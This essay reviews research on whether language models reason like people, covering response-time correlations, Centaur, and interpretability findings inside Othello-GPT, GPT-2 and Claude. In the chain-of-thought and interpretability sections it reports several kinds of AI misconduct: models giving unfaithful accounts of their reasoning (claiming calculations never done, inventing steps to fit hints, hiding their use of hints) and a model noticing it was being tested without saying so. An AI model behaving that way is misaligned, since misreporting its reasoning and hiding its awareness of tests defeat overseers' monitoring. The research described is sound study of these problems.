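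Longer stories take longer to read, so Arthur adjusted for length. The correlations for seven reasoning models then ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. Some of the variation in people's times is chance, and the best model accounted for only about 35% of the variation that any model could have explained. DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning, reached 0.20 when asked to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reached 0.33, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Some of the match may therefore come from ordinary training on text.

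The match also has exceptions. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used Italian speakers' judgments of invented words, for example whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" was closer in meaning to "alcolismo" (alcoholism). A simple program that represents words by their overlapping strings of letters agreed with people's choices 66% of the time. Five language models, all from 2025 or earlier, agreed 49–59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two reasoning models among them did not consistently write more about the pairs that people found harder.

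One possible reason is that people see letters while models receive tokens. GPT-4o, for instance, splits the invented word "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", which may break up the letter patterns that guide an Italian reader. If so, people and models were not working on the same problem. That would also suggest that the match on other tasks depends heavily on the problems used.

### The bird and the car

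In a 2026 letter to the journal that had published the original study, Dujmović objected that a bird and a car can have matching profiles of travel times without sharing a mechanism. If they travel between the same pairs of towns, both will take longer on the longer journeys, and the correlation between their times could be close to 1. The times match because the distances are the same.

De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is real and needs an explanation, but that it comes from the demands of the problem rather than from the procedure used to solve it. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, describe this as a claim about the "rational" level. Any solver that uses its effort sensibly will put more into a problem that needs more work, whatever steps it takes.

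This reply is reasonable, but it gives up most of what the proposal needs. M is a procedure, and a match is evidence of a shared procedure only if other procedures would have been less likely to produce it. Many procedures take more steps on harder problems. The match is some evidence that the system is not like Block's lookup-table machine, which would not be expected to take longer on a hard question than on an easy one. But it falls well short of showing what Pylyshyn called strong equivalence.

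Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) doubted even that the models were responding to difficulty. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, they compared 12 additions with one-digit and two-digit numbers. People took longer over the two-digit sums, but an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote about the same amount for both. They suggested that models train on examples in which harder problems come with longer solutions, and simply reproduce that pattern. They also asked whether the written steps cause the answer.

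Hu and Wang tested whether the match changes with effort. They gave gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b six of the original types of problem at low, medium and high effort settings. Across the six types, the correlation with people's times was about 0.89 at every setting. Within types, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 and hardly changed with the setting.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The settings barely changed how much the models wrote, and on arithmetic they made almost no difference. If the token counts stay the same, any correlation calculated from them also stays the same. Hu and Wang recognised this problem and concluded that the setting acts as an upper limit on length, while training determines how a model divides its effort between problems. Their statistical test was also inconclusive, because the results were only about 2.4 times as likely if the setting made no difference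 to the match as if it did.

Their arithmetic results are more informative. They compared easy and hard sums in four ways, such as adding two numbers versus three, or sums without a carry versus with one. The models wrote more for the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people down and made gpt-oss-120b write more when the sums were in numerals, but neither effect was reliable when the sums were in words.

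The carry effect comes closer to being evidence about procedure, because carrying adds work only for a solver that goes column by column. But a model that learned to write out the school method would show the same effect, whatever its internal process. Finding a reliable effect with numerals but not with words also doesn't show that the two effects differ in size.

Another result counts against the idea that models merely copy the length of the solutions they trained on. Developers often train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's chains of thought. According to Hu and Wang, an earlier study by Hu and others found that the imitators still wrote long chains, but their average correlation with people's times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the larger models, which had learned by trial and error. If copying were enough to explain the match, the imitators should have matched people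 about as well.

### When to stop

People and models can find the same problems hard and still behave differently when they get stuck. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed data on three of the problem types and compared successful and failed attempts at the same item. On ARC puzzles, people who solved a puzzle had typically spent about 27% longer on it than people who failed it. The models' chains of thought, by contrast, were about 26% longer when they ended in a wrong answer than when they ended in a right one.

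Holding the puzzle fixed matters in this comparison. People take longer on hard puzzles and fail them more often, which makes failures look slow. Within a single puzzle, failures tend to be quick because some people give up. When Wang pooled the puzzles, the two effects nearly cancelled out, and time seemed to have little to do with success.

Some people who failed had worked hard. In the quickest quarter of failed attempts, people made a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models' failed attempts contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful attempts of the same length on ARC, and more repetition on relational problems.

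Wang explains the difference with a rule for when another step is worth taking. A solver should continue as long as

E[V(after one more step) − V(now)] > κ

where V is the value of the best answer it could give, E is the expected value of the improvement, and κ is the cost of a step. Someone who sees no way forward expects little improvement and stops. A model may keep treating the next step as promising, or its training may have rewarded long answers for their own sake.

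The evidence is limited because each model tried each puzzle only once, so the analysis compares one model's failure with another model's success. The models were also bad at these puzzles. Qwen-QwQ-32B failed 380 out of 400, so the result may describe what models do when a task is far beyond them. The intuitive problems showed the same pattern, although the difference for people was not statistically reliable. On relational problems, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately, but each model made only five to eight errors on those problems.

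Unanswerable questions provide another test of when people and models stop. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) used school mathematics problems with a necessary number removed, along with other questions that can't be answered definitively. The 83 people whose data they analysed spent about as long on these as on answerable questions. Seven reasoning models probably wrote more when there was no answer, though the statistical support was modest. The models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carried on.

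The human times include time spent typing an explanation, which may have hidden a difference in thinking time. Tsvilodub and colleagues also retrained several small models with a reward that discouraged them from continuing once they had settled whether information was missing. Their reasoning chains became 44% shorter on average, and the models became better at declining to answer. This matters for interpreting all these comparisons, because it shows that a developer can make a model's pattern of effort more human without trying to copy the human procedure.

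Deciding when to stop is part of how a solver works, so these results count against a close match between people and the models tested. It is less clear that a criterion for thinking should require a system to stop when people would, since someone who keeps working on a crossword clue long after most people would have given up is still thinking about it.

### Similar scores by different routes

An experiment that divides a task into parts can detect differences that a total score would hide. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a game with four buttons. Each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in some rounds, and then has to identify the one that usually shows red.

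The best use of the evidence follows from Bayes' rule. Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the odd one. If the player presses A and sees red, the chance for A becomes

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 37.5%

and the chance for each of the others falls to about 21%. A second red from A raises its chance to about 52%. If the first press had given green, A's chance would have dropped to about 6%. At the end, the player should name the button with the highest chance. In this game, it is also best to press the available button with the highest chance in every round.

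A perfect player wins 67.8% of games. People won about 61%, and so did the best models. To find out why players fell short, Guiomar and colleagues took the evidence each player had collected and calculated how often a perfect final choice would have won. The gap between that figure and 67.8% is the loss from pressing the wrong buttons, and the rest of the shortfall comes from drawing the wrong conclusion.

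| | Lost by choosing poor evidence | Lost by drawing poor conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 percentage points | 5.8 percentage points |
| Models with extended reasoning, on average | 5.1 percentage points | 2.9 percentage points |

The totals are similar, at 7.3 and 8.0 points, but people lost most of their points at the end and models lost most of theirs while collecting evidence. After 15 rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5 with extended reasoning named a button that had, on average, an 80% chance of being right, but the button it chose to press had only a 61% chance. It evidently made better use of the evidence when answering than when deciding what to find out next. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain this, because gpt-oss-20b wrote more when choosing buttons to press than when choosing its answer.

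Extended reasoning did make the models more like people in some ways. Guiomar and colleagues fitted a model of memory in which evidence from *n* rounds ago is weighted by e^(−βn). If β is 0, old evidence counts as much as new. If β is 0.5, evidence from two rounds ago counts only 37% as much as the latest result. A negative β gives the earliest evidence the most weight. Good players had values near 0, and extended reasoning usually moved the models' values closer to 0.

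The game gives better evidence about procedure than a single correlation does, because it measures two operations separately. People and models follow the same broad steps of collecting evidence, updating their expectations and choosing, but people's expectations guide their search for evidence more reliably. This difference counts against the claim that these models have the whole human procedure for this task. It counts against the claim that they are thinking only if choosing good evidence is essential to thinking.

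### Centaur, a model trained to match people

Another approach is to train a model on human behaviour and see how well it predicts people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built Centaur by further training Llama, a language model made by Meta, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments containing more than ten million human choices. Centaur learned to predict what a participant would choose next, and its developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

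It also helped predict how long people take. According to Hick's law, response times rise with the uncertainty of a choice, measured as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of option i. Two equally likely options give 1 bit of entropy, while options with probabilities of 90% and 10% give 0.47 bits. A statistical analysis based on Centaur's entropies accounted for 87% of the variation in nearly four million response times. The figure was 75% with the original Llama and 77% with established psychological models.

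That prediction is impressive, but it isn't evidence that Centaur works the way people do. Centaur runs each token through the same layers whether the choice is easy or hard. The researchers calculated people's reaction times from the spread of Centaur's predicted choices, not from how much computation it did. This is close to Pylyshyn's case of a program that prints a human reaction time beside its answer.

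Centaur's choices raise a similar difficulty. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, point out that Centaur's training rewarded agreement with people, so we should expect agreement whatever mechanism produces it. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of explaining a machine's results by the human mechanism just because the results match. Similarly, a theory of how birds fly won't explain how an aeroplane flies.

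Da Pelo and colleagues also tested whether less plausible systems could do as well. They used a well-known experiment in which a person makes a first choice that usually leads to a particular second choice, and learns from the rewards which first choice is better. They gave other language models a description of this task to consult, without training them on human choices, and some matched people about as well as Centaur did. Models without Centaur's special training could also match human brain scans closely.

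These results make Centaur's success weaker evidence that it uses a human mechanism, but they don't prove that it lacks one. The rival systems are also language models and might share any human mechanism Centaur has. A difference that is not statistically significant may also be real.

Stronger evidence against Centaur comes from tasks that strain human abilities. Vankov and colleagues cite a test by Bowers and others in which Centaur repeated 256 digits perfectly, while most people can manage about seven. But in the four-button game, Guiomar and colleagues found that Centaur did little better than guessing, and no better than comparable Llama models. A model that used the human procedure should have forgotten most of the digits and found the odd button more often than not.

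### Shared mistakes

People also make characteristic mistakes in logic. Many accept this argument: all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, since dogs also need water and aren't flowers. Psychologists call this a content effect because the argument's subject influences a judgement that should depend only on the argument's form.

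Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, found the same tendency in the models of the time. But in a task where people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, large models generally did better than people and made somewhat different mistakes. The set-up also differed, since people clicked on cards one at a time while models had to give both answers at once.

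Some shared mistakes have disappeared as models improved. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023) reported that OpenAI's earlier models increasingly made the errors people make when they answer by instinct, and that ChatGPT then stopped making them. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* (2026) tested understanding of short puzzle statements and found that GPT-5 made no errors, while people who couldn't easily reread the statements did worse than a range of models.

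When a model makes no errors, researchers can compare its confidence with people's errors instead. Llama-2-70b, an older model, also got everything right in that test when researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. But it was less confident about statements in which people do something to each other, which people also get wrong more often. Whatever makes those statements hard for people seems to have affected the model too.

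In a newer comparison of actual errors, using Arthur's stories, people chose the official answer 82.5% of the time on stories that DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% of the time on stories it got wrong. Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models were reasoning about the stories, since a model that had memorised the answers should have got nearly all of them right.

Flaws in the test stories could explain some of these errors more simply. With two options, 47.8% is about what guessing would produce, so some stories may have two equally good explanations or the wrong official answer. Careful readers would then be marked wrong whatever procedure they used. So far, the results on errors support the modest conclusion that people and models find many of the same problems hard.

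To learn more about procedure, researchers need problems with many possible wrong answers. When there are only two options, everyone who gets a story wrong gives the same wrong answer. Brown and Burton learned so much from children's subtraction errors because each child could have written dozens of other wrong numbers.

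## What has been found inside the models

Brown and Burton had to work out a child's method from wrong answers because they couldn't observe it directly. Researchers who study a neural network can read every number inside it, change any of them and run the network again on the same problem. Some of the procedures they have found resemble human reasoning, and others are unlike anything a person would do.

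### Reading a state and changing it

Reading an internal state can show that a network contains some information, as it did with grammatical number, but researchers have to change the state to find out whether the network uses that information. They have done both with Othello-GPT, the small network that learned Othello from about 20 million games, each written as a list of squares. Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained it, never gave it the rules or showed it a board. In Othello, players take turns placing discs, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which the player then turns over.

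A simple program that read the board from the trained network's activity had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% when it read from a network of the same design with random weights, so most of the information must have come from training. When Li and colleagues altered the network's record of one disc, its predicted moves changed to match, so the network was using that record.

Nanda and colleagues later found that the network records each disc as "mine" or "theirs" rather than black or white, which makes the board much easier for researchers to read. In 2024, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* examined how the network updates this record. A person applies one rule along every line of the board, but the network seems to use many small rules, each covering a small area. One rule might apply only when a disc has just been placed on A4 and the squares beside it are occupied.

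Othello-GPT therefore has internal states that represent something and guide what it does, but it updates them with largely content-specific rules, so a rule about one corner of the board doesn't help it in another. Yet the network almost never predicted an illegal move, and someone who saw only its moves might have concluded that it had learned the general rule.

### Following a variable

Content-general computation, which works the same way whatever its inputs are about, should be easier to find in a task that requires it. Someone who reads "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q" can work out that z is 8, and could do the same with any other letters and number.

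Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, built a small network with 37.8 million weights and trained it on 450,000 short programs of this kind and no ordinary text. Each program had 16 assignments, including irrelevant chains, followed by a query for the value of one variable. Finding that value took up to four steps.

At first the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and it got about 12% of answers right. Then it began giving the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, which raised its accuracy to 56% because long chains tended to start there. Much later in training its accuracy rose to 99%, and it ended above 99.9% on programs it had never seen.

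To find out what it had learned, Wu and colleagues ran it on pairs of programs that differed only in the number at the start of the chain, such as 8 in one and 3 in the other. They copied the activity at a single point from the second run into the first. If the answer changed from 8 to 3, the number must have passed through that point. The trail mostly led through attention heads, the units within each layer that gather information from other tokens:

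1. In the middle layers, heads copy the 8 from "b = 8" to the place where b appears in "q = b".
2. Heads in the next layers copy it again, to the place where q appears in "z = q".
3. Near the end, the network matches the z in the question to this value and moves the 8 to where the answer goes.

One attention head took part in two different steps of the chain, so the network reused a part rather than learning each step separately. The network also kept numbers and variable names in separate parts of its activity. When Wu and colleagues swapped only the part for numbers, the answer changed as predicted in 92% of cases. This is good evidence that the network applies the same procedure regardless of content, at least for letters and digits.

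The finished network still uses the first-line shortcut. When the answer is on the first line, the network usually sends it straight to the end without following the chain. On the longest chains, the signal that Wu and colleagues were tracing weakened and sometimes disappeared, so their explanation of the hardest programs is incomplete. Each step also uses about one layer, so a network that works this way would run out of layers on a long enough chain, while a person with a pencil could carry on.

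### A syllogism circuit

A network trained only on toy programs may not be a good guide to models trained on human writing. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked inside GPT-2 Medium, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. With 345 million weights, it is tiny by present standards. They gave it syllogisms with the last word missing, such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The model succeeds if it gives C a higher probability than B.

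The model's early layers favour B because B came after "All A are" the first time. Several heads then detect that B has occurred twice. Another head uses this information to suppress B, and later heads carry C to the end of the text. Kim and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the activity of its heads with their average activity, which removes any information about the particular problem. The model could no longer do the task, though it still could when they did the same to all the other heads instead.

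The circuit works with any letters. It cancels the term that occurs twice and keeps the one left over, which isn't obviously a rule of logic. The invalid argument that roses are flowers because both need water also has a term that occurs twice, so a procedure like this might accept it. Kim and colleagues found the same circuit at work in other valid forms of syllogism on which the model was at least 60% accurate. Invalid forms would be a better test of whether the circuit does more than cancel repeated terms.

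When an argument uses real words, what the model has learned about the world can also interfere with its logic. From "All pilots are people" and "All people are blond", it follows that all pilots are blond, whatever anyone knows about pilots. The model still needs the circuit for arguments like this, but other heads add what it has learned about the world. Kim and colleagues saw similar suppression in newer models, including versions of Llama and Qwen. They also found that the heads worked together in more complicated ways in larger models, which they think may mean more interference.

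The researchers conclude that the models have reasoning mechanisms that carry over from one subject to another, but not abstract logical ones. The models' knowledge interferes with their logic, but in a test based on people this needn't count against them, because people's knowledge interferes with their logic too. Nobody has yet shown that people solve syllogisms by suppressing the repeated term, as the circuit does, so it isn't yet known whether the models and people use the same procedure.

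### Something like symbols

In 1999 the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-old babies strings of syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga". They could later distinguish new syllables in that pattern from new syllables in another, such as "wo fe fe". Marcus argued that, because the syllables were new, the babies had learned a rule about first and second items rather than about particular sounds.

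Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models a similar task in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The models included a version of Llama with 70 billion weights, which Meta had released for general use. A model saw a few examples that followed a pattern and had to complete a new one, so that after "dax fep dax" and "rul mip rul", it should continue "tob gan" with "tob". Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads that do this in turn:

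1. The first group compares the words and marks each one by its role, such as "first item" or "second item".
2. The second works out which role comes next, using the roles in the earlier examples.
3. The third looks up the word that has this role in the present example and passes it on as the answer.

Researchers checked this by moving the model's activity for roles from a problem with one pattern into a problem with the other. The model then tended to answer as if the pattern had changed, even though the two problems contained different words.

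This is the clearest case of content-general computation in a large model that people use. It is closer to Rosa's way of reasoning than to Tom's in the earlier example about wet streets. It doesn't show that the model has the human mechanism, because researchers know that babies can learn such patterns but don't know what steps they go through.

### Steps and plans in a deployed model

All these tasks are artificial. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic's customers were using at the time, handled more ordinary requests. They built a second network that imitates part of the model using 30 million "features", units that often correspond to something a person can name. They traced how the features affect each other, then checked their findings by altering the matching activity in the real model.

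One request was to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin", so the model was not relying only on a memorised link between the two cities. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin was also active, so the two-step inference existed alongside a shortcut, as in Wu's network.

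Another request was for a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". When they inserted "green", it usually wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. They found planned words like these in about half of the poems they looked at.

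If thinking means combining internal states that stand for things to reach a conclusion or a plan, these are small examples of it. The evidence is strong because when the researchers changed the intermediate state, the result changed to match. A person might well answer the Dallas question in the same two steps, but at that level of detail, almost any system that worked out the answer would match a person.

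### How Claude adds

Addition allows a closer comparison, because people have several well-studied ways of doing it. Lindsey and colleagues asked the same model to add 36 and 59 and found two processes running in parallel.

| The school method | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|
| Add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1 | One path looks up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5 |
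| Add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9 | At the same time, another path estimates that the sum is near 92 |
| Read off 95 | The paths combine to give the number near 92 that ends in 5, which is 95 |

The model never carries the 1. It doesn't need to, because the estimate is good enough to exclude 85, the only other nearby number that ends in 5.

The lookup for 6 and 9 also works outside arithmetic problems. In one text, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The right year is 1995, which is 36 added to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. The same features were active, and when the researchers replaced them with the ones for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The model has memorised the sums of single digits, as people do, and can use them wherever something needs adding.

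When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. They suggest that it learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums without that guidance.

People also combine estimates with exact facts. Stanislas Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues trained bilingual people on sums in one of their languages and reported in 1999 that exact answers came more slowly in the other language, but estimates did not. Brain scans suggested that the two kinds of arithmetic use partly different areas. People reject a wrong sum faster when it is far from the right one, as if they had a rough estimate before the exact answer. But to work out 36 + 59 exactly, people usually go digit by digit or turn it into 36 + 60 − 1. There is no good evidence that they work out the last digit and an estimate separately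 and then combine them.

People also don't always report their methods correctly. In a study published in 1998, Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave seven- and eight-year-olds problems like 18 + 5 − 5, which can be solved without arithmetic because the 5s cancel. Nearly 90% of the children started using this shortcut before they mentioned it. They answered too quickly to have added and subtracted, but said they had. In 2001 Kirk and Ashcraft found that adults described different ways of doing simple sums depending on which methods the instructions had hinted at.

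So a wrong explanation of how it adds doesn't set Claude apart from people. Whether Claude's procedure matches a human one depends on how finely the procedure is described. A broad description, such as "combine memorised facts about digits with a sense of size", fits Claude and perhaps some people. A test that required carrying would exclude Claude, but it would also exclude anyone who rounds 59 up to 60.

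### Whether the chain of thought is the thinking

Unlike the model's account of its sum, which came after the answer, a chain of thought comes before the answer, so it could be part of the process that produces it, and sometimes it evidently is. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a problem that required the square root of 0.64. Claude wrote out its steps, and its internal activity included the matching intermediate step, the square root of 64.

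When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, but Anthropic found no trace of one. Given a hint about the final answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that would lead to that answer. *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which reasoning models used hints to answer multiple-choice questions but often didn't mention the hints in their reasoning.

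The content of the steps may not matter at all. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues trained small networks to find paths through mazes. Some learned from examples that showed the steps of a real search before each path. Others learned from examples in which the steps came from a different maze. The second group did about as well as the first, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Even networks trained on correct steps often wrote invalid ones before a correct path.

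There is also good evidence that models use what they write. Millière and Rathkopf cite a mathematical result that a language model can't solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass through its layers. Wu's network illustrates why, since each step in a chain of variables used up some of its layers. A model that writes down an intermediate result can use it from the first layer of its next pass. Millière and Rathkopf also cite a study by Dutta and colleagues that traced several circuits that take information from the written steps and assemble it into an answer.

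A direct way to test whether a model relies on its written reasoning is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2023 by inserting mistakes into models' chains of thought. The answer often changed on some tasks and hardly ever did on others, so this reliance may vary with the model and the problem.

These results are compatible, because writing can help produce an answer without accurately describing how it was reached. Someone doing a long sum might fill a page with private marks that mean nothing to anyone else, and another person might do the sum mentally and then write out neat working for the teacher. Training on meaningless steps was enough for the maze networks, but they were small and learned only mazes, so this doesn't show that a large model could have found a long proof while writing nonsense.

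A model can also do extra computation without writing out its steps as text. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model by Geiping and colleagues that can run its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. In one question, someone making lamps out of glow sticks and jars had to get larger jars, and the model had to say what was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds and "glow sticks" after more.

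Ordinary models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. A test that looked for M only in these models' chain of thought would miss a good deal of what they do.

### A workspace inside Claude

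The 2026 result that bears most directly on a human mechanism comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude models have a small, privileged set of internal states on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. The paper compares this to the difference between what people can consciously report, such as a plan for a recipe, and what their brains do unnoticed, such as keeping them upright.

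The method asks which words a model is ready to say at a given moment, whether or not it says them. If *h* is the list of numbers that makes up the model's state at some layer, and *yᵢ* is the score that word *i* will get at the end, the researchers calculate

Jᵢⱼ = ∂yᵢ / ∂hⱼ

which measures how much a small change in the *j*th number would raise or lower the score of the word. They average these values over many texts. The result is a table, called a Jacobian, that links patterns in the middle of the network to words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) calls the set of these patterns the J-space. If someone asks Claude what it is thinking about, it tends to name what is in the J-space, and it can also bring a concept into the J-space on request.

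The researchers picked out patterns by their connection to words the model might say, so it is not very surprising that the model can report them. The model also uses these patterns for flexible reasoning, which is more significant because the method doesn't guarantee it. Gurnee and colleagues changed the patterns as well as reading them.

In 2023 Butlin, Long and their colleagues doubted that the stream of information through a language model was a global workspace, partly because it didn't seem to be a bottleneck. A small set of states that many processes can use is closer to what global workspace theory describes. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

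The resemblance may be weaker in memory. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, argues that models retain far more of what they take in than people, who filter it. In one experiment, people and models saw a picture and then rated how natural each sentence sounded. The picture pulled at least one model's ratings towards the middle of the scale but had little effect on people's. This behavioural evidence doesn't show how large the J-space is, but it is a reason not to assume that models with the human-like arrangement also have the human limit.

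The measuring tool is also new. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that some positions in the texts add a lot of noise to the average. Their improved version groups similar states, calculates a separate table for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, so the first version must have missed some of these steps.

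### How much the tools can show

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the requests they tried, and they published the cases that worked. Even in those, they saw only a small part of what the model was doing. Their second network doesn't imitate the model perfectly, and it reuses the model's attention patterns, so it doesn't show why a head gathers information from one word rather than another.

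The work is also slow. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a request of a few dozen words, and a chain of thought can run to many thousands of words. Nobody has traced the circuits behind anything like the proof of the local smoothing conjecture, yet proofs like that, rather than two-digit sums, have convinced people that models think.

Two of the largest teams have shifted away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the long-term aim of Anthropic's team had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but that it now focused more on work likely to help with safety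 immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team needed to investigate models' misbehaviour and was concerned that models would do more of their thinking without writing it down.

Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field was wrong to think that single units hopelessly mix unrelated concepts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, tested the idea on a recent open model from the Qwen family in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Most units had one main function. Switching off the weakest 92% of the units' activity on each pass raised the model's error in predicting text by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a unit, another model could distinguish passages that would activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

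If this holds up, researchers will have a much better list of the models' parts. But knowing the parts is not enough to know the procedure they carry out, as Jonas and Kording found with the chip they studied. Tigges and colleagues trace how units influence one another, but so far only in small circuits.

Another approach is to translate a model's internal activity into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and a second copy to reconstruct the state from that description. If the reconstruction is more accurate, the description must contain more information about the state. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested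 but hadn't said so.

Training rewards these descriptions for allowing a good reconstruction, not directly for being true or even readable. A language model also writes them in fluent English, which people tend to believe too easily. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main cases with other methods, such as changing the request to see whether the model's behaviour changed as the description implied.

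## What a negative result would and would not establish

Suppose psychologists establish that people plan roughly as the General Problem Solver did, by reducing the difference between their situation and their goal and treating the removal of each obstacle as a new goal. Researchers then look for this mechanism inside a language model while it plans a route across a city where a bridge is closed. The model finds a good route, but the researchers find nothing in it that represents the difference between its situation and its goal.

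### Five explanations for finding nothing

A negative result may mean that the model was not thinking. Perhaps it repeated a description of that exact detour from its training text. But there are four other explanations. The model may have planned in a different way, by trying out hundreds of routes on an internal map. The criterion may have been too specific, for instance because it required dealing with obstacles one at a time and the model dealt with several at once. The researchers' tools may have missed a state that was there. Or the model may have the mechanism but not have needed it for such an easy journey.

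| Explanation | Further test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not think | Set journeys it can't have read about, and alter any internal states that seem to stand for places | It fails on the new journeys, and altering the states has no sensible effect |
| It thinks in another way | The same test | It succeeds, and when researchers alter its record of a bridge, the route changes to match |
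| The criterion was too fine | Drop one detail from the criterion and check whether people who lack that detail can still plan | They can, and the model meets the looser criterion |
| The tools missed the mechanism | Use the same tools on a network that is known to contain the mechanism | They miss it there too |
| The model did not use the mechanism on this task | Set harder journeys, allow more computation, or try to switch the mechanism on | The mechanism appears |

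It makes sense to check the tools first, because the other tests rely on them. The hardest question is whether a model without the human mechanism, M, thinks in another way or doesn't think at all. The same experiment bears on both possibilities, and nobody can interpret it without some idea of what thinking is apart from M. Under the working definition used here, a model thinks if it has internal states that stand for things and combines them to reach its conclusion. People who reject that definition could accept every result in the table and still disagree about whether the model thinks.

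### Necessary and sufficient conditions

An animal that isn't a sparrow may still be a bird, because being a sparrow is sufficient for being a bird but not necessary. In the same way, if M is sufficient for thinking, finding M in a machine shows that the machine thinks, but failing to find M doesn't show that it doesn't think. To draw that conclusion, we would need to know that M is necessary, meaning that nothing can think without it.

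Research on people can show that people need M, for example if everyone who lost M through injury also lost the ability to plan. But machines might be able to plan without it. *Can a marker approach exclude?* (Branding, 2025) makes a similar point about research on animal consciousness. Someone who has studied only winged corkscrews might conclude that nothing can open a bottle of wine without a screw, but a device that pumps air in beneath the cork can.

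The host could have avoided this mistake by collecting everything that opens bottles and studying each type. According to Branding, this may be impossible for consciousness, because we would need a general theory to know which animals are conscious, but we couldn't build that theory without already knowing. Thinking is easier to investigate, because we can check whether a system reaches good conclusions, much as we can check whether a bottle is open. But Block's lookup-table machine would pass that check in conversation, so good conclusions aren't enough to show that a system is thinking.

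Research on people can, however, show that something is *not* necessary for thinking, since one person who thinks without it is enough. The men with aphasia are evidence that grammatical language isn't necessary. Researchers could use other exceptions to remove unnecessary details from a criterion, although this gets harder as the criterion gets looser. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (Birch, 2020) describes this difficulty for global workspace theory. In a healthy adult, the workspace sends information to systems for speech, planning, understanding other people and much else. Presumably a creature could be conscious without some of these, but studying healthy adults doesn't show how many it could lose. A strict criterion has good evidence behind it but excludes every other animal, and loosening it to cover more animals weakens that support.

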